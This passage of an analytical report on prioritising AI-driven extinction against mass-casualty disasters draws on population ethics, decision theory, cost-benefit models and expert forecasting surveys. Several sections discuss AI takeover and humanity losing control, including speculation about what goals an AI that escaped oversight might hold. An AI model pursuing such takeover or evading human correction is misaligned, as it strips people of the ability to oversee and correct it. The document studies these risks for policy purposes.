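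Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, agrees that these possible people matter morally, and even that existing would have benefited them. But she argues that McMahan also needs to show that their missing out counts against the outcome in which they never exist, and that he hasn't done so. She proposes instead that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some point in that outcome. On her view, parents have no obligation to have a third child, however happy it would be, but if they have one, they should make its life better rather than worse.

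McMahan thinks this is lopsided. Almost everyone agrees that a child's foreseeable misery is a reason not to create it, and he asks why foreseeable happiness isn't a reason to create it. Roberts answers that the miserable child exists and suffers, whereas the happy child who is never born doesn't exist in the outcome that supposedly wrongs it. If she is right, utilitarians lose their reason for thinking it far worse to kill everyone than to kill 99% of people, since killing the last 1% would add about 80 million deaths to the 7.9 billion the war had already caused. Someone who mourns unwritten symphonies could still think extinction special, because that objection doesn't depend on a loss to people who never exist. But Roberts also holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists in it, which would rule out objecting to the infertility pill for the sake of symphonies.

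### Two meanings of "continuity"

People who deny that extinction is special sometimes say that severity is continuous. They mean that it has no sharp step: a disaster with one more death is only slightly worse. In expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, continuity is an axiom about gambles. Take any outcomes A, B and C, where A is better than B and B is better than C. The axiom requires that for some probability p, between 0 and 1, a rational person would be indifferent between

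B for certain, and a gamble with probability p of A and probability 1 − p of C.

So however terrible C is, a small enough chance of it is worth accepting for a gain. Stefánsson gives the example of a project that would raise global GDP by 0.1% but might cause human extinction. If extinction is a million times as bad as the extra GDP is good, the axiom allows a risk of about one in a million, or about one in a trillion if extinction is a trillion times as bad.

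Extinction can therefore be an enormous step in severity without violating the axiom, as long as its badness is finite. Someone could also think that severity rises smoothly and still refuse every gamble that includes extinction. So whether severity has a step is a separate question from whether we should trade extinction risk against other goods.

### Can avoiding extinction have absolute priority?

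Nick Bostrom proposed that people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, points out that the rule violates the continuity axiom. Suppose B is a wonderful society, A is the same society with one person living a happy minute longer, and C is an existential catastrophe. Any gamble between A and C lowers the chance of an OK outcome, so someone following maxipok must choose B, however small the chance of C.

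Many people would refuse that gamble too. Stefánsson's argument is that they will find it hard to do so while accepting ordinary risks. Rank all possible outcomes from best to worst, with only small differences between neighbours. Now:

1. Give up the second-best outcome for a gamble that will probably yield the best one but might yield the third-best. At some odds, this looks like a fair exchange.
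2. Replace the third-best outcome in the gamble with the fourth-best, which is only a tiny bit worse. A slightly smaller chance of the bad result should make up for the difference.
3. Keep replacing the bad result with the next one down, adjusting the odds each time, until it is the worst outcome of all.

If someone is indifferent at every step, and indifference carries over from one step to the next, she must be willing to trade the second-best outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst. A similar assumption about improving the good result yields the full axiom. Earlier versions of this argument relied on another axiom, independence, under which a person comparing two gambles can ignore whatever they have in common. Stefánsson rejects independence and doesn't use it, so rejecting it isn't a way to avoid his conclusion.

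One can consistently resist by marking off a set of catastrophic outcomes, possibly without a sharp boundary, and refusing the exchange that would bring one of them into the gamble. Stefánsson adds that people who do this might still accept some risk of catastrophe for a large enough gain. In his toy example, only the worst of ten ranked outcomes is catastrophic. A person could risk it for a chance to move from the third-worst outcome to the best, but not from the second-best to the best.

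That compromise fits the intuition about the extra minute of life, but it gives up maxipok as a rule without exceptions, because maxipok also forbids the large gamble. The compromise also needs a reason for stopping at the edge of the catastrophic set. If outcomes just inside the set are hardly worse than those just outside, it is hard to see why a small enough change in the odds could never make up for the difference. So the two kinds of continuity are separate, but the best justification for violating the axiom is a real break in severity.

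Everyday behaviour somewhat supports the axiom. People cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though a car might kill them. Stefánsson replies that this doesn't show it would be irrational to refuse such risks. People may not even be thinking about the danger. One might add that being willing to risk your own life doesn't obviously give you the right to risk everyone's.

Absolute priority looks much less attractive as a rule for allocating a budget. Suppose a government can either stop an AI-assisted attack that will certainly kill a million people, or reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Leaving aside any effect of the attack on later risks, under maxipok the government should choose the second option. Even if the future holds a trillion lives, that option saves only one life in expectation. Most people who want to put extinction first don't need such an extreme rule,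 only the view that extinction would be far worse than other disasters and that we can reduce its probability by a worthwhile amount.

The public also seems to weigh extinction against other things. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* asked people how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority, and the median answers ranged from 20% to 40%. Someone who gave extinction absolute priority wouldn't need such a threshold. Someone who accepted Parfit's argument could still have one, but could reasonably set it far lower than the public did.

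### How expected loss can rise smoothly

Before a disaster happens, nobody knows whether the survivors would recover. That uncertainty can smooth out the leap at extinction. Let d be the number of deaths, q(d) the chance that humanity never recovers from a disaster of that size, and V the value of the future. Then

expected loss = d + q(d) × V.

The table applies this to a world of 8 billion people with a trillion future lives at stake, counting each future life lost as one death. All the numbers are invented. It compares a fragile world, where large disasters often prevent recovery, with a resilient one, where even a few million survivors would almost certainly rebuild.

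| Deaths | Chance of no recovery, fragile world | Expected loss (billions of lives) | Chance of no recovery, resilient world | Expected loss (billions of lives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.001% | 0.03 | 0.0001% | 0.02 |
| 800 million | 0.1% | 1.8 | 0.001% | 0.8 |
| 4 billion | 2% | 24 | 0.01% | 4.1 |
| 7.2 billion (90%) | 15% | 157 | 0.1% | 8.2 |
| 7.92 billion (99%) | 40% | 408 | 0.5% | 13 |
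| 7.992 billion (99.9%) | 80% | 808 | 2% | 28 |
| 8 billion | 100% | 1,008 | 100% | 1,008 |

After 7.92 billion deaths, the actual loss is still either about 8 billion lives, if humanity recovers, or about 1,008 billion, if it doesn't. But someone deciding beforehand which disasters to prevent has to average over both possibilities. In the fragile world, this average rises steadily with the number of deaths, and the last 8 million deaths increase it by only a quarter, compared with a 36-fold increase in the resilient world.

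The example also shows how much Parfit's comparison depends on the chance of recovery. In the resilient world, the difference between a 99% war and extinction is about 77 times the difference between peace and a 99% war. In the fragile world, it is only about 1.5 times. If the chance of no recovery after the 99% war were above one half, the difference between peace and that war would be the larger one, even for a utilitarian who counted every future life.

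Strictly speaking, the loss does not jump at the last death, even in the resilient world. A single survivor cannot repopulate the Earth, so the future is already lost before that person dies. The chance of recovery must collapse somewhere between several million survivors and one, probably over a range rather than at an exact number. But that range lies within the last 0.1% of the population, so for practical purposes it is still a sharp break in the scale.

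The smoothing fails if V is infinite. Any disaster with the slightest chance of preventing recovery then has an infinite expected loss, so the formula gives the same result for an outbreak that kills a thousand people as for extinction. If Roberts is right, future lives count for nothing in the utilitarian's sum. V is then zero and expected loss is the number of deaths, with no leap at extinction to smooth.

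The number of deaths can also be a poor guide to the chance of recovery. A fast pandemic and a nuclear war might each kill 4 billion people but leave survivors with very different prospects. An AI takeover that killed no one (d = 0) could still have a high expected loss. The formula therefore works best for comparing disasters of the same kind.

### Are all surviving futures about equally good?

So far V has been a single number, as if every future in which humanity recovers were worth the same. Bostrom thought the idea of existential risk would be most useful if likely futures fell fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, call this assumption Dichotomy and reject it. Their full paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), divides the effect of an action into two parts:

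change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P₀ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action, and K₀ is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities with the action. The first term comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the future better or worse if humanity survives.

In their main example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. Governments are considering a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but impose permanent authoritarian controls, making the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, removing the extinction risk adds about 1 in expected value and the controls subtract about 5, but someone following maxipok would still set up the world government.

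MacAskill and Assadi consider three possible arguments for Dichotomy. The first is that any decent civilization would eventually discover what is good and pursue it. They reply that an immortal dictator might discover it and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. The second is that there is a limit to how good a future can be, and most civilizations that survive would come close to it. But there seems to be no matching limit to how bad a future can be, so futures would still vary widely below zero. The third is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the alternatives, so a civilization either finds it or achieves almost nothing by comparison. They are undecided about the third argument.

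Even if it is true, they argue, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some would use their share well. The value of the future could then lie anywhere between the extremes. Uncertainty about all these questions also tends to spread out the possibilities.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the forum's readers, thought they had chosen too strong a target. He argues in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that maxipok is a heuristic and can't be true or false. Bostrom had called it "at best" a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt would judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people might follow, and he didn't think one example of a bad decision established that.

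He also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most changes that could permanently push civilization away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. If so, those changes would already be existential catastrophes, and work to prevent them would fall under maxipok. His 10% and the 5% in the world-government example are both guesses. The disagreement is about how common moderate, permanent losses are, and nobody has much evidence about that.

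Other readers raised more practical doubts. Rival governments might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. If very many groups divided up space, their good and bad choices might average out, in which case the main thing we could affect would be whether humanity survives until then.

These criticisms weaken the case for replacing maxipok, but MacAskill and Assadi's example still shows that the rule can't hold in every case. But their argument gives little direct support to a focus on mass-casualty harm. They want more work on who holds power, which values AI systems have and how governments treat digital beings. A disaster that killed a million people but left these unchanged would count for very little on their scale.

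### Losing control without dying

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) describes how some longtermists have shifted their attention from extinction to dangers such as a small group of people using AI to take power. The possible reasons she mentions are that AI systems understand human intentions better than many expected, that AI progress has been gradual enough for people to plan to seize control of it, and that US institutions look weaker. She also suspects that fashion and the need for allies played a part.

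Hutchinson remains uneasy about the change, because extinction clearly has permanent effects, whereas most human attempts to shape the distant future have failed. Ben Millwood replied that preventing extinction has such lasting benefits only if the risk later becomes very low, since otherwise extinction is only delayed. People who expect the risk to fall usually expect humanity to spread into space, but if space settlement could make survival permanent, it might also make a society's institutions and ideas permanent. This is a good point, but it shows only that the two kinds of permanence could go together, not that they are equally likely.

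In the same discussion, MacAskill questions whether AI takeover would lead to extinction. He put humanity's chance of surviving past 2100 after losing control at "80% or more". Keeping some people alive would take a minute fraction of the solar system's resources, so AI systems would need only a slight reason to do it. They might feel some concern for people, want to keep promises made during the takeover, or find humans useful for experiments. Even if everyone died, he expects that the AI systems would spread to other stars, so he sees AI safety as a question of "who we want to guide the future" rather than whether there will be a future.

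Tristan Katz, another commenter, was not convinced, and found the arguments that extinction is the most likely result of disempowerment "quite compelling". Linch mostly agreed with MacAskill but thought a takeover would probably kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. Nobody has observed a takeover, and MacAskill's estimate depends heavily on the goals of an AI system that had escaped human control. Even if such a system needed very little to keep people alive, it might readily decide that they were a threat.

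If MacAskill is even roughly right, a boundary at the last human death would leave out most of what people fear from AI takeover. The important change would occur earlier, when people lost the power to correct what happened next. That point could be hard to identify, because a government might keep formal authority over AI systems it no longer understood, and people could lose control gradually over decades.

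### Is the boundary arbitrary?

Critics of an extinction-first approach can fairly object to a sharp line between 7,999,999,999 deaths and 8 billion, because the last death brings about nothing important that wasn't already inevitable. But there is still an important difference between a disaster that humanity recovers from and one that it doesn't.

Fisheries are a useful comparison. The boundary between a depleted stock and a collapsed one matters because only a depleted stock grows back if fishing stops. Yet the boundary is vague, because the chance of recovery falls gradually. Nobody can identify the fish whose capture doomed the stock, and biologists may disagree for years about whether it has collapsed.

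The same is true of humanity's ability to recover, whether it loses that ability through deaths or through loss of control. How much the difference matters depends on what the future would be worth. For someone who shares Parfit's view of future generations and expects them to live long and well, the difference could be by far the largest between any two disasters. Someone who accepts Roberts's view and sees no separate value in art or science would find no comparable break in a scale based on deaths. She could still object to a takeover for what it would do to the people living under it.

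## Cost-benefit models: what the present generation alone would justify

Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, without settling how much future generations matter. Economists and philosophers have applied the same method to disasters that could kill most or all of humanity. If this analysis justifies heavy spending, people who reject Parfit's argument about extinction still have a reason to support that spending.

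### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. The OECD's *Mortality risk valuation in policy assessment* describes two ways to estimate it. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or observe choices they already make, such as taking a dangerous job for higher wages.

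The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis, in *Value of statistical life* (2026), recommends 5.87 million Australian dollars.

Now take a disaster that would kill everyone in the United States, and a policy that would make it 0.1 percentage points less likely. With illustrative inputs of 330 million people and $10 million per statistical life, the policy is worth

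0.001 × 330 million × $10 million = $3.3 trillion,

or $10,000 per person. If the benefit arrived only after ten years, an economist would discount it, to about $2.5 trillion at 3% a year or $1.7 trillion at 7%. These are the most the country should pay. If a $50 billion programme would achieve the same cut, it should pay $50 billion.

MacAskill made the same calculation in an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), and put the answer at "over $1 trillion", though he didn't expect the government to spend that much. Toby Tremlett, the host, doubted that the value of a statistical life is meaningful at this scale, because officials designed it for much smaller trade-offs. His objection is reasonable for large risks. At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 10% chance of death would be worth $1 million to each person,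 which most people don't have. The objection is weaker for a reduction of one in a thousand, which is about ten times the size of the risks that researchers usually ask about.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this reasoning to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. Their main risk estimates come from Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a 17% chance of at least one global catastrophe in the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

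Ord's 10% estimate includes futures where people survive but lose control, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a risk of mass death. If many AI takeovers would leave most people alive, their 17% is too high, and a method that counts only lives saved would put no value on preventing those takeovers.

The 17% matters less than it seems to, because it doesn't enter the calculation of benefits. Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that they expect to cost less than $400 billion, and assume that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They then value that cut:

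1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying.
2. A cut of 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
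4. If the government pays all the costs at the start and the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test, even counting only the 80% of the benefit that would go to Americans already alive. Most of the inputs are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

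On their cautious inputs, the programme would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points, though they have little direct evidence that it would achieve even that. They imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and judge that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That estimate seems plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion. About $300 billion is for biosecurity, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. They argue that the biosecurity measures would pay for themselves by preventing pandemics about as bad as COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth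 $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost each year. Most of the programme is therefore justified by preventing disasters far smaller than the catastrophes it is named for. The AI spending has no similar justification from smaller disasters, but on the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion would be worth spending if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

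### Would a longtermist policy do much better?

Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as one that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. One reason is that the measures that best reduce existential risk, such as AI safety research and pathogen detection, are also cheap ways to save people alive now. Governments spend so little on these measures that both policies would start by funding them.

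Their other reason is that safety measures make each other less useful. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first probability, and a detection network might halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. The extra measures that only a longtermist would fund come last, so they achieve less.

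Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that a longtermist government would spend less on preventing nuclear war than one guided by cost-benefit analysis. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. A longtermist government would also build refuges from which a few survivors could restart civilization, though these would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges from what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, which at $5 per American comes to $1.65 billion a year.

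The claim is persuasive for research and disease surveillance, which cost present people little. It is much weaker for slowing AI down. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts only existing people. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that cured ageing would give them 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases their life expectancy if

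(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If the technology extended the average to only 60 years, they should still accept a risk of up to 33%. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom's models often recommend a delay, though typically of less than ten years. Someone who cared mainly about future generations might gladly wait a century, while everyone now alive died of old age.

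In a discussion of the paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom described the life-years calculation as one possible component of a more plausible view. But the calculation shows that concern for the present generation can support taking large risks with AI as well as spending money to reduce them.

Shulman and Thornley also consider their policy politically feasible because US agencies already use cost-benefit analysis. That reason looks weaker now. The Environmental Protection Agency is abandoning its longstanding practice of putting a dollar value on health benefits when it sets pollution limits, according to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026).

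### When does a million deaths outrank extinction?

Extinction and mass-casualty harm can be compared by the same reasoning. Suppose that, over some period, there is a 10% chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. Its expected death toll is 100,000. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, so it has the same expected toll if its probability over that period is 1 in 80,000. If its probability is higher, extinction is the greater risk.

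Adding future generations lowers the probability at which the ranking flips. All the inputs in the table are illustrative. The figure of 30 billion future lives is the upper end of a projection that assumes birth rates stay low, which Thorstad (2023) reports in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom once called the largest figure conservative.

| Future lives counted | Extinction probability at which the ranking flips |
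|---|---|
| None | 1 in 80,000 |
| 30 billion | 1 in 380,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 million billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The first row is enough for many people to rank extinction first, even if they place no value on future people. Extinction would have the higher expected death toll at any probability above 1 in 8,000, even if the attack were certain. The median AI researcher's estimate is 5%, which is 400 times that threshold, though it also covers severe disempowerment. Valuing future people changes the ranking only for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely.

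Two changes to the example would strengthen the case for prioritising the attack. If all its victims were American, and the US government counted only American lives, extinction would count as 330 million deaths instead of 8 billion, and would outrank the attack only if its probability were above 1 in 3,300. The attack might also lead to extinction later, for instance by starting a war. If it had a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing so, extinction from other causes would need a probability of at least 1 in a million to outrank it, however many future lives we counted, because the attack would put those lives at risk too.

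Dividing a budget between risks requires estimating how much spending would reduce each one. If $1 billion would cut the chance of the attack by one percentage point, it would save 10,000 lives in expectation. The same money would save as many people now alive if it cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 800,000. That reduction is tiny, but nobody knows how to check whether a research grant has achieved it.

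### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that the very large numbers of future lives belong in such calculations. In the simple model of *High risk, low reward*, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk per century is 20% or 2%. A higher risk makes the cut larger but shortens the future it protects, and the two effects cancel out. A fixed cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundredth as much when the risk per century is 20% as when it is 0.2%. Arguing that humanity faces many grave dangers therefore weakens the case for a one-time reduction in any one of them.

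In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies this to published estimates. Bostrom multiplied 10 million billion future lives by a one-in-100-million reduction in risk and concluded that the reduction was worth 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that those lives exist only if humanity survives for another billion years. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long would require keeping the risk below about two in a million in every century. A reduction that looks tiny could therefore require enormous improvements, mostly by people not yet born.

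Thorstad also reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. In one of their models, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes and assumes that the programme reduces risk only in this century. These changes raise the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

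The remaining mistake is to assume that the future population will be as large as Earth or space could support. Thorstad adds that if only 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, wars and famines might prevent between a hundredth and a tenth as many future lives as extinction would. That would strengthen the case for working on sub-existential catastrophes, but only very large ones. If the dead would have had an average number of descendants, a disaster would need to kill about 80 million people to prevent a hundredth of future lives.

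The usual reply is that humanity is in a time of perils, when risk is high but will later fall. If the risk per century falls from 20% to 0.1% after two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad's case against a short dangerous period leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the period by putting civilization under a single body able to manage the other risks, which is a serious omission for a report on AI policy. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill thought AI-enforced institutions could make some features of society permanent this century. If safety were one of them, the risk could stay low.

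Future populations might also consist largely of digital minds, and Thorstad accepts that such populations could grow much faster than human ones. But Shulman and Thornley don't need either reply, because their calculation leaves out future generations. Background risk hardly affects their result, since even at a risk of 20% per century, someone saved today would have less than a one-in-ten chance of dying in another such disaster over the next 40 years.

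### How far the answers move

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the formula for expected loss does not supply the probability of a disaster or the size of the loss. Models that share this formula can reach very different conclusions. Under Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a benevolent planner would accept a one-off risk from an AI takeover only if it were below 0.28%.

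Estimates of how much to spend are just as sensitive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a 1% chance that AI causes extinction in about a decade. He assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. With no weight on future generations, optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises optimal spending to 29.5%.

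Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

The effect of spending is as uncertain as the risk itself. On Jones's starting assumptions, $400 billion would reduce the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume for their programme. Their programme also covers pandemics and nuclear war, which could explain some of the difference, but neither figure comes from observing a programme that worked. If the initial risk in Jones's model is 0.1% instead of 1%, recommended spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero, although a 0.1% chance of extinction still means 8 million expected deaths.

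## Forecasts of mass death and of extinction from AI

Cost-benefit models need a probability for each disaster, and for AI those probabilities come from surveys of experts and forecasters. The most useful surveys for setting priorities ask the same people about both mass death and extinction. If respondents think AI is 100 times as likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone, they expect nearly all such disasters to stop short of extinction. If they think it is only twice as likely, they expect half of them to end in extinction.

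### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. They invited 826 people who were in their own database or recommended by other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The 272 who qualified came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

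The researchers divided AI risk into 24 categories. Experts rated only the categories they knew about, so the number of ratings per category ranged from 34 to 163. For each category, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the five years to September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

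The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. These are averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, whereas most other studies report medians. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the 18 figures together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

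The experts then assumed that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 9% for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with ours. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The largest risks fell the most, which may mean that the experts thought them easier to reduce, or only that they started higher. The researchers didn't specify the efforts, so each expert could have imagined different policies.

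### Deaths or dollars

The word "or" in the definition of catastrophe makes these results hard to use. An outcome could reach the top level of the scale through any of ten kinds of harm, including financial loss, environmental damage and loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, a research group that helped run the study, explains that experts had to use the highest level that applied. An expert who expected AI to cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone should therefore have called that catastrophic. So if the chance of catastrophe is 21%, the chance of a million deaths could be anywhere from zero to 21%.

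The experts' written comments show that some thought mainly about money. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion in lost pay would count as catastrophic even in "benign or flourishing paths for the future". Other comments treated $20 billion a year as the cut-off for catastrophe, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion over five years, and held that AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks had already passed it.

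Another expert imagined an AI system running laboratory experiments and accidentally creating a virus that "leaks and kills humanity". That outcome and the one with the unemployed engineers both fall in the top level of the physical harm scale, which covers "more than 1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity". We therefore can't tell from the study how likely the experts thought extinction was, or how much more likely they thought a million deaths were.

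Environmental harm, at 12%, tied for the highest risk after mitigation. Few people would expect the energy use of data centres to kill a million people by 2030, so other kinds of damage probably account for most of that figure. It is harder to guess how much of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks comes from deaths, because the category combines engineered epidemics, which could easily kill a million people, with computer crime, which mostly causes financial losses.

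Saeri and colleagues report that their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. But the Metaculus question they cite is about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so it has the same problem of counting either deaths or financial losses. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) and an announcement by the University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, both kept the "or" when they described the findings. Anyone who remembers only "10%" and "a million deaths" will think the experts gave a much more alarming result than they did.

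The study is better evidence that specialists expect serious harm of many kinds than that they expect mass death. A government deciding whether to prepare for an AI-assisted epidemic or for bank fraud would need a separate forecast for each.

### A tenth of humanity, or everyone

Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, had asked about two levels of severity separately in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, debated them in teams and then revised them, and they could win prizes for good written reasoning.

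Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives both questions. One asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the other for the probability that it would cause extinction, which included reducing the population below 5,000. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, called both outcomes types of existential catastrophe. But the first would not be existential if humanity recovered.

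The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of the smaller disaster by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The two groups disagreed greatly about how dangerous AI is, but much less about how often such a disaster would end in extinction. The experts' figures imply that it would about a quarter of the time, and the superforecasters' figures imply a little under a fifth. These are ratios between group medians, so they may not match what any individual believed.

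The gap between the two outcomes was much bigger in both groups' shorter-range forecasts. For 2030, the experts' estimate for the smaller disaster was about 18 times their estimate for extinction, and the superforecasters' was 100 times. This makes sense if today's AI could help kill many people but only a far more capable system could kill everyone.

The level of severity also changes which danger looks worst. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Someone who accepted these forecasts could reasonably put nuclear war first to prevent mass death, but AI first to prevent extinction.

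With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Their figures also imply a 1.75% chance of a disaster that kills at least 800 million people but not everyone, which adds at least 14 million. If such disasters killed a quarter of humanity on average, they would add 35 million, slightly more than extinction. For the period to 2050, the smaller disasters account for 5.6 million expected deaths even if each kills only 800 million people, compared with 2.4 million from extinction. On the AI experts' figures, extinction accounts for more expected deaths at both dates, unless the smaller disasters would kill more than about a third of humanity on average.

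On the superforecasters' figures, someone who ignores future generations would therefore have good reason to concentrate on smaller disasters for the next few decades.

Neither question covers outcomes in which humanity is disempowered but most people are still alive. If MacAskill is right that humanity would probably survive an AI takeover, the tournament's questions left out most takeovers, and its extinction forecasts are a poor guide to the risk of existential catastrophe.

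### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of AI as capable as people would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers and also asked some of them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median was again 5%.

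These surveys include disempowerment, which the tournament left out, but they combine it with extinction and have no questions about smaller disasters. The results show that many people who build AI take the worst outcomes seriously, but not whether they think a million deaths are twice or a thousand times as likely as extinction.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a round held in May and June 2026, which included one question about a much smaller disaster, an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks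 or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

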